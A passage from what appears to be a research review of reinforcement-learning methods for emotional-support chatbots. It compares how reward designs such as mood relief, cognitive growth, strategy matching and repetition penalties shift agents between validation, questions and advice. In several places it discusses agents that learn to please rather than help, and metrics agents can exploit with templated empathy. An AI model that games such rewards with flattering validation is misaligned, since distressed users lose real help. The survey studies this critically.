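| 3 | Praises the effort | 5 | 5.0 | Asks if its summary is correct | 2 | 2.0 |

Each value is the reply's own score plus a discounted share of the next value, and the figures fit a discount factor of 0.85. The first straQ* reply is worth 3 + 0.85 × 8.3, or about 10.1. Wang and colleagues note that straQ* trades a lower initial score for a higher total and moves smoothly through the three stages of support. Their version of the stages places affirmation under action, so praising the seeker counts as reaching that stage even if no one has proposed an action.

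The example is not very reassuring for someone worried about validation. The straQ* agent asks no questions and makes no suggestions, and it praises the seeker's progress without finding out how much they still drink. The untrained model's opening question had a higher immediate score than straQ*'s opening restatement. Its long-run value was lower only because two repetitive summaries followed it. If the second and third straQ* replies had followed the question and kept their scores, the question's long-run value would have been about 11.1 (4 + 0.85 × 8.3), higher than the restatement's.

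The seeker never answered that question, either, because all the replies in the example respond to the same recorded ESConv messages, which the seeker had written to a human supporter. An answer might have made a much better third reply possible, but the calculation doesn't include that potential benefit.

### Planners judged by their success rates

Two other planners, PPDPP and DialogXpert, do learn from a critic model's assessments of the seeker's mood. However, their main results are success rates and conversation lengths, which don't show what strategies the planners used.

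*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* describes how PPDPP's planner first learns to predict the human strategy labels in 1,040 ESConv conversations. During reinforcement learning, the planner then receives the critic's score when the conversation ends and a small penalty, such as −0.1, for each earlier turn. A question that prolongs the conversation by one turn therefore lowers the total reward by about 0.1, much less than the half-point difference between the critic's scores for "better" and "solved".

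Rakib and colleagues' DialogXpert paper reports that PPDPP succeeded in 84.6% of ESConv conversations within eight turns, compared with 76.9% for an agent with no planner. PPDPP's success rate was 73.1% without reinforcement learning and 83.8% without the initial training on human-labelled data. The reward clearly raised the agent's success rate as judged by the critic, but the agent could have achieved this by reassuring people more, advising them better, or both.

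Kim and colleagues tested a PPDPP agent on their own simulated seekers. It scored 4.45 for suggestions and 4.64 for exploring the problem, both lower than their emotion-trained agent, but the seekers' remaining distress was about the same (1.83). Agents can apparently relieve distress to a similar degree while giving different levels of practical help.

In a sample conversation from Rakib and colleagues' paper, a seeker tells the PPDPP agent that they have read an email about cost cuts and fear losing their job. The agent acknowledges the distress, says that anxiety is normal and that the seeker has the strength to cope, and promises that the two of them will find ways to cope. The conversation ends when the seeker says they are ready to do so, and the agent has asked no questions and made no specific suggestion by then.

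Given the same case, DialogXpert's agent asks the seeker to say more in each of its first two replies, then reassures the seeker and reflects their feelings in the next three. It doesn't suggest anything specific either. In a third sample, an agent using the DPDP planner recommends exercise, deep breathing and support from other people. Each sample is a single conversation, so they show only that planners trained for the same task can produce very different mixes of validation, questions and suggestions.

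DialogXpert's choices also depend heavily on a model that is never trained. At each turn, this model picks the four most suitable of the eight strategies, and the trained network chooses among those four. In the one worked example, the shortlist contains reflection, restatement, affirmation and a question, so the network could not have chosen a suggestion, whatever value it had learned for one.

DialogXpert's reported results also used an exploration rate of 50%, so about half its choices ignored the learned values. Its best version still succeeded in 98.8% of ESConv conversations, in an average of 2.3 turns. Without reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 94.0%, in an average of 3.5 turns. The test is undemanding if an agent can choose half its strategies at random and almost never fail, and Rakib and colleagues acknowledge that the critic sometimes ended ESConv conversations too early.

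Rakib and colleagues' human evaluation is no better evidence about questions. Four annotators compared DialogXpert with PPDPP on 20 ESConv conversations and preferred DialogXpert 60% to 35% on "identification". Kim and colleagues use that term to mean exploring the seeker's situation, but Rakib and colleagues' instructions define it as acknowledging and reflecting the patient's feelings. DialogXpert's clearest advantage was therefore in something close to validation. Rakib and colleagues also report wins on comforting and overall effectiveness, but don't claim one on suggestions.

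### Learning from rewritten conversations

Hong and colleagues come closest to showing that rewarding a fall in distress can increase practical help. Their reward was how far the seeker's distress rating fell over the conversation. For new conversations, GPT-3.5 predicted the final rating from the transcript. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on ESConv conversations and on versions with the weak replies rewritten in hindsight.

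Fifteen people then talked with this agent and four others, three times each. They rated each agent from 1 to 5 on how well it comforted them and on how much it helped them identify solutions. The last column of the table gives the average fall in distress on ESConv's scale.

| Agent | Comforting | Identifying solutions | Fall in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a prompt | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
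| Imitation of the best ESConv conversations | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on invented conversations | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Imitation of the best rewritten conversations | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on rewritten conversations | 3.5 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

The most useful comparison is between the two agents that used reinforcement learning. They had the same algorithm and the same kind of reward, but one learned from conversations that GPT-3.5 had invented from scratch and the other from rewritten conversations. People found the two equally comforting, but the agent trained on rewritten conversations reduced their distress more, and they rated it much more helpful with solutions (4.2 against 2.7). The training conversations thus seem to have affected practical help a great deal.

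Hong and colleagues say the agent trained on invented conversations only empathised, while their hindsight agent recommended things to do. Their sample conversations broadly support this, although both agents ask questions. When a user says work is stressful, the hindsight agent asks what about it is stressful and what helps them relax, then suggests talking to friends and family, breathing exercises, meditation or music. The other agent asks about the user's worries but ends by saying it hopes they get through it.

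The rewriting step may explain some of the difference. In the printed example, the model rewrites three of the supporter's replies to a teenager under pressure from their parents, and all three new replies end with a question. One replaces an instruction to "make sure you do it" with reassurance that the teenager can go at their own pace, then asks how they feel. Rewriting can therefore add questions to the training data that the agent might never have tried on its own. The new replies are also gentler and less directive, so they add validation.

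The study was small, and ratings varied widely between users. The participants chose a problem from ESConv to talk about, so they may not have been distressed themselves. Hong and colleagues don't report how often each strategy appeared, so the higher rating for solutions could reflect more suggestions, better ones, or both.

### Menus, starting points and horizons

Three features might explain why these agents seem less prone to validation than the RLVER agents that Wang and colleagues trained at Tencent. Some choose from a fixed list of strategies, some start from human strategy labels, and some count rewards from much later in the conversation.

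| Agent | Reward based on mood | Fixed menu | Learns from human strategy labels | Latest score that counts | Evidence about strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-trained agent | Yes | Eight strategies | No | Third message | Quality ratings |
| straQ* | No | Eight strategies | Yes | End of conversation | Accuracy and bias |
| PPDPP | Yes | Eight strategies | Yes | End of conversation | One sample conversation |
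| DialogXpert | Yes | Four of eight each turn | No | End of conversation | One sample conversation |
| Hindsight agent | Yes | None | No | End of conversation | User ratings and one sample |
| RLVER | Yes | None | No | End of conversation | Counts for some strategies |

Choosing from a fixed menu of strategies makes a planner more likely to try rare ones. If a planner began by choosing evenly among eight strategies, a group of sixteen samples would have an 88% chance of including at least one question, compared with about 32% for a model that asks as rarely as GPT-4o-mini. But PPDPP's sample, which contains only reassurance, suggests that a menu doesn't ensure variety once training is under way, and DialogXpert's shortlist reintroduces the untrained model's preferences.

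Some systems vary their strategies because a prompt tells them to. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, the prompt for the model that rates possible strategies forbids using the same one twice in a row, so a varied mix in the resulting conversations is partly due to that rule.

Letting an agent combine strategies in one turn could also reduce the competition between them, since a validating reply can still end with a question. When Zhu and colleagues trained such an agent with reinforcement learning, the share of turns with several strategies started at 7.05%, fell slightly, and then rose to 12.50%. They mainly rewarded the agent for matching human strategies, so it is unclear whether a reward for improving mood would have the same effect.

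Human strategy labels have the strongest evidence behind them. In straQ*, learning to predict the labels produced nearly all of the fall in bias. Human supporters ask far more questions than most chat models do, so an agent first trained on their choices starts out asking more questions. It could lose that habit in later training, but it also has more chances to learn when questions work. These findings don't show whether the agent keeps asking questions once it is rewarded for improving the user's mood. PPDPP's success rate was almost the same with and without initial training on labels, and nobody has published its strategy mix in the two cases.

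A longer horizon alone doesn't seem to be enough to preserve questions and suggestions. RLVER's reward ran to the end of the conversation, and validation still rose. Kim and colleagues also trained their emotion agent with a horizon of five messages instead of three. Its suggestion rating was slightly lower (4.68 against 4.74), its rating for exploring the problem was the same, and the remaining distress fell slightly, from 1.86 to 1.82. Their candidate replies contained so few questions that a longer horizon could do little to increase them. Hong and colleagues' two reinforcement-learning agents both learned from end-of-conversation rewards, but only the one trained on rewritten conversations earned high ratings for finding solutions.

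## Rewards that combine relief with other aims

Some developers have changed what the reward measures instead of lengthening its horizon. Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, trained an agent called NeMo on two rewards at once, one for emotional relief and one for cognitive growth, meaning that the seeker understands the problem better or has a better plan for dealing with it. A reply can therefore earn some reward if it makes the seeker clearer about what to do but no happier.

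NeMo started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model as RLVER, which makes RLVER a natural comparison.

### Weighing relief against growth

Both rewards come from MindFlow, a simulated seeker that Bo and colleagues built to produce them. MindFlow represents the seeker's emotion as two numbers, valence (how pleasant it is, from −1 to 1) and arousal (how tense or activated the seeker is, from 0 to 1). It represents the seeker's thinking as two short texts, one on how they see the problem and one on what they plan to do.

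Bo and colleagues assume that people are most open to guidance at a moderate level of arousal, and less open when they are very agitated or very flat. Each simulated seeker has a personal curve that sets how much cognitive growth counts at a given turn:

w_cog = f(x) / f(a), with f(x) = x^(a·d) · (1 − x)^((1−a)·d), and w_emo = 1 − w_cog.

x is the seeker's current arousal, a is the level at which this seeker is most open to guidance, and d sets how steeply the curve falls on either side. For a seeker with a = 0.3 and d = 10, cognitive growth has a weight of 1 at arousal 0.3, 0.44 at 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.7. The weight is also low, at 0.04, when arousal is 0.05, so the formula also prioritizes comfort when the seeker shows almost no arousal.

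After each reply, MindFlow first judges whether the reply matches the seeker's current need, an idea taken from the optimal matching hypothesis. It then uses the rest of the conversation to work out how much the seeker's emotion and thinking change. The reward is the gain in each score two turns later, G_emo and G_cog, multiplied by the current weights:

R = w_emo · G_emo + w_cog · G_cog.

In one of Bo and colleagues' sample conversations, the seeker is worn out from trying to help someone who has withdrawn from everyone. At the first turn the weights are 0.8 for relief and 0.2 for growth, and both scores stand at 40. The agent sympathises at some length, then asks about recent interactions. The seeker describes suggesting a weekend walk and getting a flat refusal, and the agent uses this answer to suggest that listening may work better than advice. By the third turn, relief has reached 48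 and growth 43, so the training formula would give the first reply

R = 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0.

After one turn, the scores had reached only 43 and 42, which would have given the same reply a reward of 2.8. Most of the gain came after the agent used the seeker's answer. The first reply both offered comfort and asked for details, which shows that an agent can still ask a question when its reward weights relief heavily.

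### When relief and growth conflict

When one score rises and the other falls, Bo and colleagues drop the weights and count each gain or loss for half. Without this rule, a large gain in relief could offset a loss of understanding.

Suppose one reply to the same seeker raises relief by 8 points but lowers growth by 3, perhaps by endorsing a mistaken view of events, while another challenges the seeker, lowering relief by 3 and raising growth by 8. The weights would give the first reply 5.8 and the second −0.8, while equal weighting gives both 2.5. For a distressed seeker, the rule thus removes the advantage that misleading comfort would have over a helpful challenge.

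The effect reverses once the seeker is ready for guidance. With weights of 0.2 for relief and 0.8 for growth, the same challenge would earn 5.8 without the rule and 2.5 with it. The rule can also make the reward drop abruptly. When relief has a weight of 0.8, a reply that gains 8 points of relief and leaves growth unchanged earns 6.4, but it earns only 3.5 if growth falls by one point. A small error in the simulator's scoring can therefore change the reward substantially.

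### Guidance and clarification

Bo and colleagues tested the agents on 100 new simulated seekers in conversations of up to ten turns. The table gives MindFlow's scores for relief and growth, followed by ratings of the agents' skills from 1 to 5. The "warm-up" column shows NeMo before reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Base model | RLVER | NeMo, warm-up only | NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional relief | 61.1 | 74.0 | 82.6 | 88.9 |
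| Cognitive growth | 56.7 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 69.3 |
| Empathy | 1.92 | 2.16 | 2.14 | 2.20 |
| Non-judgment | 4.12 | 4.58 | 4.65 | 4.70 |
| Guidance | 1.34 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| Clarification | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1.72 | 1.87 |

NeMo had the highest rating on every skill in the table, with its clearest leads over RLVER in guidance and clarification. RLVER, whose only reward was an emotion score, also beat the base model on both, so on this test rewarding emotion did not weaken the skills it supposedly puts at risk. Changing the aim did not guarantee an improvement, since an agent trained with value reinforcement scored 1.32 for guidance and 1.34 for clarification, slightly below the base model.

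RLVER's advantage over the base model was less consistent elsewhere. With simulated seekers from the PPDPP set-up, RLVER scored lower than the base model on guidance (1.34 against 1.47) but higher on clarification (1.26 against 1.05). NeMo scored higher than both models on guidance (2.08) and clarification (1.58). On conversations from PsyDial, RLVER again beat the base model on both skills, and it slightly outscored NeMo on clarification (1.88 against 1.83).

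NeMo and RLVER also differ in more than their rewards. Before training NeMo with its two-part reward, Bo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on replies that DeepSeek-V3.2 had rewritten with access to the seeker's hidden needs, keeping only the replies that matched those needs. This warm-up produced about two thirds of NeMo's total gain in clarification and two fifths of its gain in guidance.

These ratings measure how well the agents guide and clarify, not how often, and they don't show that other responses replaced validation. In a separate safety test, NeMo scored higher than the base model on exploration and clarification (3.42 against 2.86), support and action (4.82 against 4.18), and validation and collaboration (4.25 against 3.88), so an agent can apparently improve at all three together. In its lowest-scoring reply in that test, NeMo still made the familiar mistake of not asking any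 questions. A seeker said that constant criticism of their clothes had made them afraid to go to work, and the agent responded with sympathy and a suggestion to take deep breaths.

Four college students compared complete conversations that NeMo and RLVER had with the same simulated seekers, without knowing which agent was which. They preferred NeMo on most of the four dimensions: natural flow, attentiveness, depth of connection and overall quality. None of these measures whether the agent explored the problem or gave useful advice, and the students were judging conversations they had not taken part in.

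### Changing one part of the reward

The closest test of whether rewarding relief alone skews an agent's skills compared three versions of NeMo with fixed reward weights: relief only, growth only, and an equal mixture. The relief-only agent did better on empathy, non-judgment and overall quality but worse on skills related to thinking through the problem. This fits the concern about mood rewards, though the result comes from one training method and one simulator.

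But the relief-only agent scored higher on the average of relief and growth than the equal-mixture agent, and the growth-only agent scored lowest. Bo and colleagues suggest that people often benefit more from empathy early in a conversation. A developer who responded to the worry by rewarding only insight and planning could end up with a worse agent.

Two more versions show how the horizon and the changing weights affected guidance and clarification. The last column is the average of relief and growth.

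| Version | Guidance | Clarification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 1.55 | 1.72 | 73.5 |
| Looks ahead one turn | 1.66 | 1.50 | 75.4 |
| Equal weights throughout | 1.89 | 1.65 | 74.5 |
| Full NeMo | 1.88 | 1.87 | 79.1 |

In the version that looked ahead only one turn, clarification ended at 1.50. If that version began from the same warm-up as the full version, training reduced its clarification from 1.72, while the full version's rose to 1.87. This is some of the most direct evidence for the argument that clarifying a problem helps a turn or more later. However, looking ahead three turns gave worse overall results than looking ahead two. Bo and colleagues attribute this to noise from later replies, which makes it harder to tell what the first reply achieved.

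Equal weights gave the same guidance rating as the full version, so the changing weights seem to matter more for clarification than for guidance. The changing weights also worked only with the rule for conflicts. When Bo and colleagues applied them at every turn, even when relief and growth moved in opposite directions, the average was 72.8, lower than with equal weights and slightly lower than after the warm-up alone.

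Rewarding "cognitive growth" also does less to offset warmth than the name suggests. Growth scores correlated at 0.88 with ratings of non-judgment but only 0.39 with ratings of guidance. Most of what raises the growth reward may therefore be the same kindness and acceptance that raise the relief reward.

### A simulator that assumes the theory

NeMo's training and its main test both assume that agitated seekers respond best to comfort and calmer ones to guidance. Bo and colleagues built this rule into MindFlow and rewarded the agent for following it, so a high score shows that the agent learned the rule, but not that the rule holds for real people. The rule could be wrong, since upset people in Nils and Rimé's film experiment felt better immediately after hearing a positive reframing.

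Bo and colleagues offer two kinds of validation. In one, four college students rated 100 single steps of the simulation, judging whether the weights, the change in the seeker's state, the next message and the reward were reasonable. The students generally judged them reasonable, though a rating of 3 out of 5 was enough to count as reasonable. These ratings test only whether the simulator fits people's expectations.

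The team also ran the simulator with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in place of DeepSeek-V3.2. The existing agents ranked much the same, but NeMo's lead over RLVER in cognitive growth shrank from 9.5 points to 0.6. The 0.6 figure is doubtful because all three of NeMo's scores in this check are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for GPT-4o as an agent. One entry may be a copying error.

The results with other simulators and on PsyDial are better evidence, because their designers did not use MindFlow's arousal curves. NeMo's guidance ratings remained well above RLVER's on PPDPP's seekers and on PsyDial. Nobody has yet tested whether people in distress feel or cope better after talking with NeMo.

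### Scoring criteria that change by turn

Huang and colleagues, who replaced RLVER's emotion score with criteria that change during the conversation, call their method CARE. Before each reply, a separate model reads the conversation and writes a scoring sheet with three headings:

- Cognitive empathy covers understanding the seeker's view and helping to reframe it.
- Affective empathy covers recognising and validating feelings.
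- Proactive empathy covers strengthening the seeker's ability to act.

Each heading d has a weight w_d and its own criteria, and the reward is

R = Σ_d w_d · (average score on the criteria under d).

In one example, the seeker has a leaking pipe and a brother who won't help. The scoring sheet gives proactive empathy a weight of 0.45, cognitive empathy 0.30 and affective empathy 0.25. The sample reply averages 3.5 out of 5 for both proactive and cognitive empathy and 2.5 for affective empathy, for a total of 3.25. Swapping the proactive and affective weights would lower the total to 3.05. That difference is modest, so in this example the wording of the criteria may matter more than the weights.

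An ablation supports this. On SentientBench, the simulated-seeker test used for RLVER, full CARE scored 91.4. Giving the three headings equal weights reduced the score to 64.2, and replacing the tailored criteria with six fixed ones reduced it to 41.6.

Huang and colleagues trained the model that writes the scoring sheets partly on human choices of strategy. They grouped ESConv's questions and restatements under cognitive empathy, its reflections, affirmations and self-disclosure under affective empathy, and its suggestions and information under proactive empathy. They fine-tuned the model on about 1,500 scoring sheets, then trained it on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. The model received a higher reward when its sheet scored the preferred reply higher and when the sheet's weights reflected the strategies in that reply.

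Learning from those preferences changed the priorities. Before it, cognitive empathy had the largest weight throughout a conversation. Afterwards, affective empathy (comfort) had the largest weight until around turn eight, when cognitive empathy overtook it. CARE's training conversations lasted eight turns, so on average comfort had the largest weight for nearly the whole conversation. Proactive empathy still played a minor role.

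The trained agent moved from paraphrasing and advice towards reappraisal, which suggests that a high weight on affective empathy doesn't require constant validation. In another example, a parent blames themselves for a son's withdrawal. The sheet puts affective empathy first, yet the high-scoring reply disputes the self-blame. This reply challenges the parent, but a challenge that absolves the seeker is much easier to hear than one that finds fault.

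CARE's reward affected a second agent differently. MICA, another system for training support agents over long conversations, produced an agent that mostly paraphrased. With CARE's reward instead of MICA's, the agent asked more questions, gave more information, and used more reappraisal and empowerment. This is direct evidence that a new reward can increase questioning. The same reward reduced advice in one agent and increased information in another, so its effect depends on the agent's initial behavior and how developers train it.

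On EQ-Bench 3, CARE's version of RLVER scored lower on warmth than the original with all three judge models and higher on pragmatic support. With GPT-5.5 as judge, warmth fell from 10.2 to 7.8 and pragmatic support rose from 5.6 to 6.5. The lower warmth did not seem to bother the fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology who compared single replies from CARE's version, the original RLVER and MICA. Leaving out ties, they chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6% and MICA's 23.9%.

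Huang and colleagues counted strategies in conversations from *EMPA*, a benchmark that Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) designed to track a seeker's psychological state over a whole conversation. Its simulated seekers can resist help, which makes it harder for an agent to succeed with pleasantries. But EMPA divides a seeker's needs into the same three kinds of empathy as CARE's scoring sheets, so part of CARE's gain, from 26.1 to 95.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, could come from the shared theory. With GPT-5.5 as judge, the gain was much smaller, from 19.2 to 38.4. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues also warn that metrics which agents can exploit encourage templated or exaggerated empathy.

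CARE's reward contains no mood score, so these results can't show what happens when a developer adds other criteria to a mood score. Huang and colleagues also didn't count strategies in the versions with equal weights or fixed criteria, so it is unclear which part of the scoring sheet shifted the mix of strategies.

Two related papers give little evidence of how their rewards change the mix of strategies. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates criteria for each user from their history and personality, but it trains and tests on single replies and doesn't count strategies. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a combination of empathy, information, naturalness and strategy, looking up to three turns ahead. Its main results show 65.1% accuracy in matching ESConv's strategies, but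 not which strategies the agent overuses.

### Rewarding the human choice of strategy

Zhou and colleagues target the strategy mix directly. They reward a model for matching the human supporter's strategy and vary the reward with how well the model already predicts that strategy.

They sample ten replies to each conversation. Let c be the share that use the human's strategy, and let e measure how widely the ten are spread over the eight strategies:

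e = −Σ_s p(s) · log p(s),

where p(s) is the share of replies using strategy s. If at least one reply matches the human's choice, the reward is

r = c + 1 − e / log 8,

which favours settling on an answer. If none matches, it is

r = e / log 8,

which favours trying different strategies. A small penalty for moving away from the starting model applies in both cases.

Suppose the human supporter asked a question. If all ten replies affirm the seeker, c, e and the reward are all 0. If five affirm and five make suggestions, none matches the human's strategy, but the reward is 0.33 because the replies vary. If six affirm and four ask questions, c is 0.4 and the reward is about 1.08. If all ten ask questions, the reward is 2, the maximum. Rewarding variety could help a model that rarely asks questions to try them.

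The published formula, though, gives every reply to the same conversation the same c and e, and GRPO would subtract anything that all the replies share. The working version presumably distinguishes between replies in some way the formula doesn't show.

The table gives preference bias on ESConv, where lower means less lopsided. The plain reward covers only a correct strategy and a correct format.

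| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ESConv | 1.79 | 1.30 |
| Fine-tuning, then plain reward | 1.73 | 1.27 |
| Fine-tuning, then accuracy and confidence reward | 1.12 | 1.03 |

Rewarding correct choices alone hardly changed the bias, but the combined reward reduced it substantially in Qwen and somewhat in Llama. The combined reward also raised agreement with the human choice, from 22.8 to 28.2 for Qwen on a 100-point F1 scale. The improvement is less impressive when compared with simpler methods. With two examples in its prompt, the untrained Llama model had a bias of only 0.81, though its agreement was much lower.

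Three annotators compared this agent's replies with the plain-reward agent's for 50 ESConv conversations. They found the new agent's reply more satisfying in 41% of comparisons and the plain-reward agent's in 25%. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often either agent asked questions, validated or made suggestions. A lower bias score could come from more questions or from errors spread more evenly over other strategies. Zhou and colleagues also didn't measure seekers' distress, so the study can't show whether the less biased agent brings more relief, or how much of the improvement would remain after further training on mood.

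### Penalising repetition

An agent may repeat one comforting formula if it works, so *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the reward for replies that resemble others. Before replying, the agent writes out three steps: an analysis of the conversation so far, a judgment of the seeker's emotion from the text and sometimes a facial image, and a choice of strategy. A reward model gives half a point for each sound step and half a point for a reply at least as good as a reference. Correct formatting adds one point, for a maximum of 3.

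The penalty then divides this reward:

R = r / [ (1 + τ·s_history) · (1 + τ·s_group) ],

where s_history is the reply's average similarity to the conversation so far and s_group its average similarity to the other replies the agent has just sampled. The factor τ is close to 0 for very short replies, such as greetings, and close to 1 for longer ones. A long reply that earns 3 points, with similarities of 0.4 to the conversation and 0.6 to the other replies, ends up with about 1.34. If both similarities were 0.3, it would keep about 1.78.

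On ESC-Eval, a test with five-round simulated conversations, the penalty had these effects on average scores out of 100:

| Dimension | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 67.9 | 78.5 |
| Empathy | 91.0 | 92.7 |
| Suggestions | 86.5 | 89.3 |
| Safety | 96.3 | 91.6 |

The gain in diversity is large, but it mostly restored what training had removed, since the untrained model scored 77.4 with an ordinary prompt. The suggestion score rose by about as much as scores vary between measurements. Safety fell by more than that, so pushing an agent away from its usual replies may make it less safe when the usual reply is the careful one.

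The penalty also acts on wording, which is only loosely related to strategy. An agent could largely avoid it by validating the seeker in ten different ways. A good restatement, or a follow-up question that uses the seeker's own words, could lose reward for resembling the conversation. Wang and colleagues report diversity and suggestion scores, but they did not count the strategies in the agent's replies before and after adding the penalty, so it is unclear whether this happened. Their reward also doesn't measure the seeker's mood. PEER therefore shows how to reduce repetition after training for quality, but not whether the same penalty would stop an agent trained on relief from validating too much.
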